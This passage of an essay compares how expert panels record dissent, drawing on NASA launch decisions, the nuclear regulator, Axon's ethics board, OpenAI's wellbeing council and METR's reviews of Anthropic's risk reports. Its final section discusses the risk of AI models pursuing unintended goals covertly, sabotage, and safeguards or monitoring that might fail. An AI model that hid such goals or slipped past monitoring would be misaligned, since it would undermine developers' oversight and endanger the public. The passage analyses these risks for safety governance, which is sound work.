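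That may be enough for a dispute about principles, since anyone can judge the argument. The dissenter's identity matters more on technical questions, because the dissenter may be the panel's only virologist. Names also let outsiders look for conflicts of interest. EMA publishes its members' declarations of interest, so anyone can compare them with the list of dissenters. Dang wants both majority and minority positions signed to deter special interests.

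Publishing dissenters' names also exposes them to pressure. CHMP members have some protection, since they may not have direct financial interests in the drug industry and governments may not give them instructions that conflict with their scientific work. Members other than the rapporteurs should avoid contact with the company during an assessment and must report any that occurs. However, members elect their chair by secret ballot, presumably because they find it harder to oppose a colleague openly than to oppose a drug's approval.

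AI specialists often have less protection, because many depend on developers for access or future work. Sixteen people who sign a dissent together are much safer than one person who signs alone. If a panel requires dissenters to sign, a lone dissenter could therefore stay silent when the panel most needs to hear the objection. But anonymity offers little protection on a small panel, because everyone will guess from the subject who wrote a two-page argument about virology.

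A panel could reasonably publish names by default and let someone outside the company and the agency grant exceptions when a member faces a specific risk. The decision-maker would still learn the name in confidence, and the public would see the dissenter's field and financial ties. If the field would identify the member, the panel could describe it more broadly. The exception should cover members of the majority too, because an expert who approves an unpopular model may also face threats.

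### What a useful minority opinion contains

In a minority opinion, a panel member should state where they disagree, what evidence supports the disagreement, what would change their mind, and what the decision-maker should do. The table compares the lecanemab dissent with one an AI panel member might write about an invented model.

| Part | Lecanemab dissent | Invented AI dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Point of disagreement | The benefit is too small to justify a risk of fatal side effects | The company's monitoring may miss attempts to use the model for cyberattacks |
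| Evidence | Results and side effects from one main trial, and reports from patients already using the drug | The company tested its monitoring on an earlier version of the model |
| What would change the writer's mind | A clear demonstration that removing amyloid slows the disease | The monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 planted attempts on the current version |
| Action sought | Refuse authorisation | Wait for that test, or limit the model to vetted customers until it is done |

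The lecanemab dissent is strong on the first two parts but vaguer on the third, because the dissenters did not say how much slowing would have been enough. Without a number to compare later results with, each side can interpret new evidence in its own favour.

It also lacks a fallback recommendation. Dissenters have usually lost the vote, so they should say which safeguard they would most want if the decision-maker goes ahead. The lecanemab dissenters came close when they criticised the follow-up study for monitoring only treated patients. They could have asked the Commission to require an untreated comparison group, a condition it could have imposed without rejecting the drug.

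These four parts fit on a page, but probably not in a footnote, where the International AI Safety Report records dissent. Dissenters should share a draft before the majority finishes its text, so that the majority can correct mistakes and answer the strongest points. If the panel has only a few days, even four sentences would be enough for the decision-maker to know which test to run next.

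## NASA's formal procedure for dissent before a launch

A written minority opinion can change a decision only if someone with the power to act reads it in time. When a manager rejects an engineer's objection, NASA's procedure sends it to a more senior manager, who must reply in writing. NASA adopted this procedure after losing two space shuttles and 14 astronauts.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986. NASA's flight readiness review, which ends with a poll of everyone taking part, had cleared it for launch 13 days earlier, as TIME recounts. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised waiting because the rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. NASA officials challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections. The presidential commission on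 the accident found that the officials who made the final decision never learned of those objections.

In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, and Columbia broke up during re-entry. The accident board found that the engineers had been made to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. It recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme.

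An escalation procedure would have helped more with Challenger than with Columbia, because the Thiokol engineers had a clear recommendation that needed to go one level higher, whereas the Columbia engineers had a concern and needed resources to gather evidence that would confirm it or rule it out.

### How a dissent moves up

NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a "Formal Dissent" as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. Until 2020 the agency called it a "Dissenting Opinion". NASA's early guidance, *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, lets dissenters decide for themselves whether an issue is significant enough, but excludes objections that amount to "I would prefer…".

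Under NASA's directive NPR 7120.5F, any member of a project team can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or file a dissent. If there is time, the dissenter and the opposing side then write a joint document containing the facts they both accept, each side's position with its reasons and consequences, and their recommendations. A representative of each view must approve the text. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice of it. In urgent cases, the two sides can present their positions orally and write them down afterwards.

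Management records its decision, gives it to the dissenter and files it with the project's records. A dissenter who is unhappy with the decision can appeal upwards, "even to the NASA Administrator".

The joint document is the best part of this procedure. A manager cannot weaken the objection when summarising it, because the dissenter has to approve the wording. A senior official can also tell from the list of agreed facts whether the two sides disagree about the facts or about something else.

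NASA also gives certain engineering, safety and medical officials "technical authority", and their funding does not come from the programme they oversee. They guide dissents through the process and can file their own. A decision that leaves some risk to safety needs their formal concurrence, as well as the consent of the people who would bear the risk or their official spokesperson. These officials are not fully independent, however, because a project's manager has to agree to the appointment of its engineering authority.

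The procedure has other gaps. While a dispute continues, a manager may "proceed at risk" after informing the next level up. This makes sense for a design that engineers can still change, but an appeal is of little use after launch. The directive's section on dissent also sets no deadline for a reply. Management has to document its decision, but the text does not explicitly require an answer to each of the dissenter's arguments. A manager could comply with a single sentence, and a similar reply from an agency would not tell a panel why it was overridden.

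### Starliner: months of argument before a decision

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first flight with a crew, taking the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and Starliner could dock only after the crew and ground controllers got four of them working again. NASA spent the summer working out whether the two astronauts could safely fly home in the capsule.

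Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, signalled that they expected a return on Starliner, but other parts of NASA disagreed (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). Rumours of formal dissents circulated. Officials replied in mid-August that there was nothing to dissent from because NASA had not yet reached a position (The Space Review, 2024, *Whither Starliner?*). Russ DeLoach, the agency's safety chief, said he was focused on combating "organizational silence". When officials asked staff whether they had enough data to decide, most wanted more work done.

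On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, because engineers still could not predict how long the thrusters would keep working. The decision was unanimous among NASA's representatives but very close, SpaceNews reported, and Boeing would have been willing to carry the crew. The doubters got the outcome they wanted, and this looked like a success for open debate. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, told reporters, "I wouldn't say it was a yelling screaming kind of meeting." *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* (Tribou, 2025) says that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, commended the agency's handling of the mission in its report on 2024.

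An independent team then interviewed 66 people for an inquiry that NASA released in February 2026. One of them recalled that "there was yelling in meetings", according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Another compared arguing against the programme's view to "pushing a rock uphill". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reported that witnesses also described people berating safety engineers on muted microphones. Staff saw programme and Boeing leaders as "dismissive of dissenting views", according to extracts published by SpaceQ (2026).

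These are memories of a bitter argument, and the investigators also found that crew safety was the main subject throughout. But several people brought up the unprofessional behaviour without being asked. Someone who looked only at the unanimous result would have missed all of this.

The dissent procedure did little to help because it applies only after a decision has been made. For most of the summer there wasn't one, and it was unclear who would make it. In December 2025 the safety panel blamed this partly on NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a serious close call while Starliner was still at the station. Declaring either would have put the agency's safety office in charge of investigating. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, partly because its reporting rules were ambiguous, according to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost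 Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, attributed the delay to concern for the programme's reputation.

Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the safety panel, thought NASA had also started from the wrong assumption. Many staff believed their task was to prove Starliner safe for the crew. Precourt would have ruled Starliner out and planned a return on another spacecraft "unless and until" engineers could ensure the failures would not recur. Some of the people interviewed felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, the same reversed burden of proof that the Columbia engineers had faced 21 years earlier.

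Formal dissent works poorly against an assumption that nobody has announced as a decision. The same problem could easily arise at an AI company that sets a release date and then asks its safety staff whether they have found a reason to postpone. By the time an executive formally approves the release, staff with doubts may have spent weeks trying to prove the model dangerous. They should be able to file a dissent about who bears the burden of proof as soon as testing begins.

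The inquiry led NASA to class the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and to admit that its wish to have two companies flying astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Isaacman promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the faults. As of June 2026, the next flight, which will carry only cargo, could still be a year away (Spaceflight Now, 2026).

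### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2022 the uncrewed Artemis I mission came back from the Moon with a heat shield that had lost charred material in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that the shield was not porous enough to let hot gas escape during re-entry, so the gas built up and cracked it, as jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257* explains. The agency kept a nearly identical shield for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere instead. Scientific American reported that making a different shield would have meant more delay.

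Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields at NASA, thought this was a mistake. He told AccuWeather that he had spent months trying to get the agency's leaders to listen. Because he was no longer on a NASA team, the dissent procedure gave him no right to a joint document or a written decision.

Isaacman invited Camarda to a meeting with NASA's engineers on 8 January 2026 and let two reporters attend. Camarda expected a technical discussion, but according to his *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Isaacman opened by declaring the decision to fly final, and Camarda was not allowed to present his position. Isaacman said afterwards that he had "full confidence" in the agency's analysis (quoted in The Silicon Graybeard, *As we approach the flight of Artemis II to the moon*, 2026). The meeting made NASA's reasoning more public, and few agencies would have invited their critics.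 But the shield and the flight plan stayed the same, and an objection is very unlikely to change a decision that the person in charge has just called final.

Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent team that reviewed the damage. He said NASA would not want to give its astronauts such a "deviant heat shield", yet KQ2 presented him as one of those who believed the mission was safe but accepted that there was unknown risk. A readiness poll would have recorded that opinion as a plain yes.

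Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April (NASA, *Artemis II Heat Shield After Splashdown*, 2026). In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed that the heat shield "performed as expected". Lausson (2026) reports in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* that it had nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Paul Hill, a member of the safety panel, called its condition "highly satisfying" (quoted in *Raumfahrt*).

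### What a safe flight can show

The safe landing by itself is very weak evidence against Camarda. Suppose a critic puts the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 20 and the agency puts it at 1 in 200, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. After one safe flight, the probability that the critic is right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.995) ≈ 49%.

After a safe flight, the probability that the dissenters are right falls by only one percentage point, because both sides expected the crew to survive. It would take 64 safe flights in a row to bring that probability below 5%. Losing one crew would raise it to about 91%, but waiting for that evidence would be unacceptable.

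The damage to the shield is much better evidence than the landing. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* quotes Howard Hu, who managed the capsule's programme, predicting before the flight that the shield would lose some charred material but less than on Artemis I. The number of damaged areas fell from 103 to nine, which fits that forecast well and supports NASA's explanation of the original damage. It does not settle whether NASA knew enough in January to be so confident, or whether it should have accepted the remaining risk to avoid a delay. If NASA and Camarda had each recorded a forecast of the damage in a joint document, the October analysis could have tested both.

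Starliner also landed safely, without its crew, in September 2024. A thruster on the crew capsule failed on the way down, but a backup worked, so the astronauts would have been fine, as officials said. The later inquiry found that anyone on board would have died if the backup had failed too. The officials who kept the crew off the capsule would have been right to do so even if every thruster had worked.

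### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, an employee who disagrees with an agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel of staff who were not involved in the original decision reviews it, and the employee can suggest someone for the panel. A senior manager decides after reading the panel's report, and the employee can appeal. When the case is over, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file.

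This should work better than NASA's procedure when senior managers don't know the subject well enough to judge between two specialists. It is also slower, which matters less for a plant that will run for decades than for a launch or the release of an AI model.

In 2013 Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment met the earthquake standards in its licence. Geologists had found another fault nearby. The review panel disagreed with Peck, partly over which earthquake standard applied. The agency rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. Peck did get a review by colleagues and a reasoned answer, but a duty to answer can't guarantee more than that.

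The NRC prohibits retaliation, but some employees who used its dissent channels have said that their careers suffered. Retaliation is hard to prove because a manager can usually find another reason for a poor appraisal. NASA's rules partly protect its technical authorities by having managers at their own research centre, outside the programme they oversee, sign their appraisals. AI companies could do the same for the people who test their models.

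### Delay, tactical objections and unread files

Taking dissent seriously can delay missions and disrupt crew plans. The decision to bring Starliner back empty extended its crew's trip from about a week to about nine months, and two other astronauts lost their places on the next flight to make room. In January 2024 NASA postponed Artemis II from late that year to September 2025, partly because of the heat shield, according to The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024). The mission flew in April 2026. Most of this delay came from technical problems that NASA would have had to investigate even if everyone had agreed.

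Poor organisation also wasted time. The Starliner meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case NASA decided the crew's return there. A named decision-maker and a fixed decision date would have saved them a lot of time without silencing anyone.

Someone who dislikes a project could also file one objection after another to slow it down. The joint document discourages this because weak objections are easier to spot beside a list of agreed facts. A stricter threshold for dissent would be riskier, since managers could use it to dismiss serious concerns as preferences. A safer rule would accept any first dissent and require new evidence or a new argument for a second one on the same decision.

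Escalation can also fail when the person who hears the final appeal is not independent. In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim administrator a letter of formal dissent against "rapid and wasteful changes" dictated by the White House, Flying reported. They described a culture of fear at the agency, and the administration dismissed their objections. The interim administrator belonged to the cabinet whose policy they were disputing, so he was hardly an independent judge of it. At an AI company, an appeal that ends with the chief executive has the same weakness if the chief executive is pushing for the release. The final appeal should go to someone who can stop the release and does not gain from it.

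Finally, a dissent can be filed without anyone considering it. *Dissenting Opinions*, from NASA's safety office, acknowledges that decision-makers never heard some technically sound objections before past accidents, and it tells managers to seek out dissent. But there seem to be no public figures on how many formal dissents NASA's staff file, how long the answers take or how often a decision changes. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a quiet year means that staff agreed or that they were afraid to object. An AI developer or regulator could publish those three figures without naming anyone. It could also require whoever approves a release to sign a statement listing every unresolved dissent and the reason for going ahead despite it.

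## Axon's AI ethics board: a company overrules its advisers

NASA's published rules entitle a dissenting engineer to a decision from a more senior manager. Experts who advise a private company have only the rights that the company gives them. In June 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun and police body cameras, announced that it would develop Taser-armed drones for schools. Its AI ethics board had just voted against a much smaller trial of such drones with the police. Nine of the board's twelve members then resigned.

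Axon had set up the board in 2018 to advise it on civil rights and civil liberties. The members included academics, civil liberties advocates and two former police chiefs. They knew that their role was purely advisory and that Axon had rejected some of their earlier advice.

### A year of review and a split vote

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to build a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. The members who later resigned described their review in a public report, *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). The board considered only the use it found most persuasive. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who face an armed person from further away often use a gun. A drone could carry the Taser closer and might save that person's life.

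The board first designed a pilot with strict safeguards and then voted on whether Axon should run it. A human would have to decide on every shot, and a supervisor confirm that it followed the rules, before the Taser could fire. Police would need permission from legislators to use the drones. Footage of each incident would go online, and Axon would disable the drones of any agency that misused them.

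Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. Only three studies addressed cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, police used force 10% more often after they received Tasers, with no matching drop in their use of guns. A British study found a 23% increase, but more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but only in a training exercise.

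In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. All twelve members wanted fewer police shootings and took the drone's potential to save lives seriously. The four supporters thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities, but the eight opponents did not trust the police to follow them. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, and their quality varies widely. Many enforce their own rules poorly, and officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another.

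The two sides may have been answering slightly different questions. The supporters were judging a small trial, while the opponents were also considering what would happen if it succeeded and Axon started selling armed drones widely. The board could have voted separately on a pilot that Axon promised not to expand without further review. If several opponents had accepted that pilot, Axon would have learned that their main objection was to later sales.

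Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, described the meeting in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. Members "went around the room" and said how they felt, argued, and then voted, so they knew roughly where everyone stood before the vote. But they had spent a year on the subject, so they probably had less reason to follow one another than members of an FDA committee that meets for a day.

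### Two days' notice of a different plan

The board was starting to write its report when, on 31 May, an Axon employee emailed Friedman about the schools plan. Members had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Axon now wanted to install drones in schools and other public places and link them to camera networks, so that a remote operator could stop a gunman within 60 seconds. The board had never evaluated this use and had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance.

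Friedman repeatedly urged the company to wait, but it announced the plan on 2 June. Near the end of its press release, Axon (2022) disclosed that a majority of the board had advised it not to proceed with police drones. It did not give the vote count or the majority's reasons. The board had not yet had a chance to explain those reasons to Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive.

Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Smith said he was "done waiting for politicians" to stop such attacks. He was also "catastrophically disappointed" that the police had taken more than an hour to confront the gunman, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He wanted a public debate about drones, which he thought safer than sending in more people with guns, and he denied trying to profit from the tragedy.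 Danielle Citron, a law professor who resigned from the board, believed he sincerely wanted fewer people to die from gunfire.

None of this explains why Axon hurried. The board's report was due in autumn 2022, and Axon did not expect a working prototype until 2023 or a complete system until 2024. Friedman asked, "What's the emergency?" Even a short review would have exposed practical problems with the plan. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which a Taser cannot penetrate. A drone also cannot open a classroom door, which Axon later suggested solving by cutting holes in the doors.

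On 6 June the nine members resigned and Smith paused the project. It is unclear how much the resignations contributed to the pause. Dastin and Dave reported for Reuters that the pause "did not stop" most of the board from resigning, whereas the former members wrote that Axon paused the project in light of their resignations. Smith knew about the resignations when he made his statement, because it mentioned them, but he had also faced four days of public criticism. Police Magazine reported that he called the school drone "an idea, not a product", although Axon had earlier announced that it had "formally begun development".

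### How the split vote was used

Smith told Reddit users that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone proposal. But the chiefs had voted only on a police pilot with every safeguard in place, so their votes were not evidence that they supported using drones in schools. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser who had also voted for the pilot, called the schools plan "fanciful" and resigned.

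The public first saw the supporters' arguments in January 2023, in one paragraph of the former members' report, which has more than two pages on the opponents' reasons. The supporters thought the chance to substantially reduce police killings justified a small trial, and some gave particular weight to the requirement for democratic approval. Jordan-McBride co-wrote the report, but neither former police chief did. Dissenting members at the European Medicines Agency write their own reasons, and Axon's board could have asked the four supporters to do the same on the day of the vote.

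On Reddit, Smith also explained why the board had no power over the company. He said its purpose was to bring in "police-skeptical" views, and that a board with governing rights would need more members who favoured the police's side. This is a reasonable argument against a veto, and it makes the 8 to 4 vote somewhat weaker evidence against the pilot than the same vote from a balanced board would be. But it doesn't justify giving the board two days' notice, since sceptical advisers are most useful before a company has committed itself in public.

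### Why members resigned

The board could not block a product, delay an announcement, or enforce Axon's commitment to consult it, and members could not appeal to anyone above Smith. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine members who resigned wrote that Axon had broken that commitment.

Board members had also signed non-disclosure agreements that covered possible future products. They could comment on the drone because Axon had announced it. If the company had developed it quietly, they could still have resigned, but they might not have been able to tell the public why.

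Apart from their advice, the members' most valuable contribution was their reputation. Outsiders often attacked them for working with Axon, which they accepted because they thought they could influence the company. By resigning together, they made it much harder for Axon to present the drone as ethically reviewed. One member resigning alone would have been less effective, because Axon could have replaced that person with little press coverage.

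Members can protest by resigning only once, however, and those who object most are the most likely to leave. Neither former police chief was among the nine who resigned. If the three remaining members had voted again on the police pilot without changing their minds, the result would have been at least 2 to 1 in favour. One of the three, Giles Herdale, told Reuters that he could have more influence "in the tent than outside it". Staying can give a member more influence while the company still listens to its advisers, but Axon's board disbanded soon afterwards.

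### What Axon lost and kept

Axon lost its independent advisers and had to postpone the drone, but it showed little sign of financial damage. Its shares rose nearly 6% after the announcement and fell only 0.5% on the day of the resignations. The company also kept the idea. At a company conference in January 2023, Smith demonstrated drone technology and announced partnerships with several drone makers. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company whose drones can make a noise as loud as a rifle to distract people.

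By September 2023, Axon had a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is led by an Axon executive vice president and reviews "a limited number of products per year". That month, The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reported that Axon's website had no public reports from the council and no longer had the old board's reports. Axon said it had no armed drone for sale and that interest was highest in areas of public safety where one could save the lives of officers and the public. That use was much closer to the one the old board had voted against than to the schools plan.

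Axon has also moved away from advice that it once accepted. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Smith agreed that it raised "serious ethical concerns", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition with about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, using their cameras to check for roughly 7,000 people on police watch lists. Smith called this "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate, the Associated Press reported. The province's privacy commissioner received the police's risk assessment on the day the police and Axon announced the trial.

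Six years of technical progress can justify a change of mind. But outsiders cannot tell whether the technology has improved enough to meet the board's objections without seeing Axon's evaluations, which Friedman wanted the company to publish.

In November 2026 Axon announced a $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio (SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026)). Axon will become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S.* (2026). The deal gives Axon a much larger role in police drones than it had when its ethics board resigned, though it does not mean that Axon will arm those drones.

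### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

A unanimous board may not have stopped Axon either. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on how AI affects mental health and emotions (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). Hours later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, a feature later known as "adult mode".

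OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisers unanimously warned against adult mode, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access the mode. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". At one point the company's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, so errors at that rate could have given about 12 million of them access.

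OpenAI kept working on the feature. In March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely but said adult mode was still coming. It wanted to concentrate on other products and also mentioned internal concerns and technical challenges. The council's warning may have contributed to the delay, but a faulty age check would have been a good reason to wait even if every adviser had supported the launch.

The public learned about this disagreement from a newspaper. A leak can reveal that advisers objected, but the journalist's sources choose which remarks get out. The "suicide coach" line spread widely, but readers learned little from it about what evidence would have satisfied the council. OpenAI could have published the advice with its own reply when it postponed the launch.

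### How company boards differ from public panels

Public agencies also override their panels, as the FDA did with aducanumab. But agencies must follow legal rules, and outsiders can sue if they think an agency has broken those rules, as medical groups did over the US vaccine committee.

Axon and OpenAI had no comparable legal duty to consult their advisers, publish the advice or explain why they rejected it. They also chose their own advisers. Axon promised to consult its board and agreed to a public report, but it faced no legal penalty for breaking its promise to consult. OpenAI says its council advises while the company "remains accountable for the choices we make", which leaves open to whom. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but that "law needs to be a backstop".

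### The case for company boards

A company board can influence a product before any regulator knows it exists. Axon's advisers learned about the Taser drone more than a year before the public did, when the company could still have changed the design cheaply. A board can also react quickly. Friedman convened an emergency video call the same day he received Axon's email, whereas a US agency would normally need weeks to arrange a public meeting.

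Axon sometimes took the board's advice. It kept face recognition out of its body cameras for six years, withdrew a tool for collecting social media data, and supported legislation on licence plate readers. It also set up a group of community representatives after the board insisted that Axon's real customers were the communities that police serve. The board may not deserve all the credit, since public opposition was also pushing large technology companies to stop selling face recognition to police. But few American laws would have required any of these steps, so some might never have happened without the board.

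A company could keep these advantages and still give its advisers more protection. Their contracts could guarantee them a month's notice before the company announces any product they have reviewed, or any new use of one. The contracts could also let each member publish their vote and reasons once the product is public. Axon would still have been free to announce its drone, but all twelve members could have published their arguments that day.

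## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's published disagreement

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments that its AI models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Each time, METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion but disagreed with part of its case. Axon's ethics board had not finished its report when Axon announced the school drone, whereas METR was able to publish its objections in detail. A simple count of yes and no answers would have left those objections out.

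### What a risk report claims

A risk report is an AI developer's published argument about how much danger its models pose. In Anthropic's first, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's released models might act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Two other researchers wrote an internal review, METR wrote an outside one, and Anthropic published both reviews with the report.

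In February 2026 Anthropic published the first risk report that its safety policy required. In it, the company assessed the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, based on what it knew about its models' abilities and its safeguards. The July version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate sections on preparing the reports, redacting them and choosing outside reviewers.

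Anthropic rates risk in words, and its ratings have been getting worse. In February it rated the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, as "very low". In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it expected to need faster progress on safeguards. By August the misalignment rating was "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

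The August report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's case on misalignment rests on eight claims. The company argues that its models probably cannot do much harm covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It says severe misalignment that it has not noticed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general, and that the expected harm is low if such misalignment appears only in certain situations. If any of this is wrong, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably still prevent a catastrophe, though it is less sure of them against a hidden problem that affects everything a model does. It also claims that it has considered the right scenarios, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model.

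A reader can reject several of these claims and still accept the rating. For example, if the models cannot do much harm covertly, it matters less whether Anthropic would have noticed any hidden goals.

Anthropic writes the report, chooses the rating and decides what to redact, with some internal checks. An internal "Stress-Testing Team" could read the redacted passages of the Mythos Preview report. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own AI model and so not a fully independent reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can also ask for an external review but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

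A bad rating would not necessarily stop Anthropic from continuing. The critic Nathan Calvin complained that the current policy drops the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without a fixed rule for what each rating triggers, the report can influence decisions only by persuading people, including Anthropic's leaders. Those people need to know whether the argument behind the rating is good.

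### Agreement for different reasons

In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models the right goals. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

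If a ballot had asked "Do you agree that the risk is low?", METR would have voted yes, and its vote would have looked the same as that of a reviewer who accepted all eight of Anthropic's claims. METR might well have voted no if the ballot had asked whether Anthropic had shown that the risk was low. The rosiglitazone panel's verdict depended on the question in the same way.

The reasons matter most when the next model arrives. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if the model is capable enough to cause one, its goals would lead it to try, and the safeguards fail. The table gives invented estimates of each probability from a company and a reviewer who agree about the total risk.

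| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable enough | 20% | 0.4% |
| It has dangerous goals, if capable enough | 5% | 50% |
| The safeguards fail, if both are true | 10% | 50% |
| **Risk from the current model** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |
| Risk from a later model that is certainly capable enough | 0.5% | 25% |

Both put today's risk at one in a thousand, so they would vote the same way. Their estimates differ by a factor of fifty for a later model that is certainly capable enough, even if nothing else has changed. A decision-maker who knew only that both had voted yes might assume the verdict would also hold for that model. METR's researchers have found that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly, so a verdict that rests mainly on limited abilities may not stay valid for long. A panel should therefore record which claim its verdict depends on and what test result would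 show that the claim no longer holds.

This takes little space. Mowshowitz covered the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", and readers learn more from that than they would from a yes vote. The heading leaves out why METR thought the risk was low, but one more sentence would have covered it.

### Five reviews that agreed with Anthropic

METR had agreed with Anthropic and criticised it before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk was low, with one main disagreement. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but found weak support for some of the narrower claims.

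In May METR (2026) went further, judging that the evidence in the February risk report was inadequate to establish its conclusion. The report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but it agreed with the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of work in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of them.

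The tests are better evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated much of its research might keep quiet about it. But METR was right to use everything it knew when it estimated the risk. A panel that considers only the developer's evidence is judging the quality of the developer's argument rather than estimating the danger. The decision-maker needs to know both. If the danger is high, they should act at once, but if the danger is low and the argument is poor, they can allow the release and demand a better report.

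METR published two versions of its May review. The original covered the risk report as METR had received it, and the updated version covered the changes METR expected Anthropic to make in the public report. METR recommended the original to readers. If reviewers publish only their opinion of a corrected report, readers don't learn how good the company's work was before outsiders checked it.

| Review | Did METR agree with the overall risk rating? | Main reservation |
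|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Yes | One main disagreement with the company's case |
| METR, March 2026 | Yes | Weak support for some narrower claims |
| METR, May 2026 | Yes | The report's evidence did not establish its conclusion |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Yes, as a best guess | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| METR, November 2026 | Yes | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

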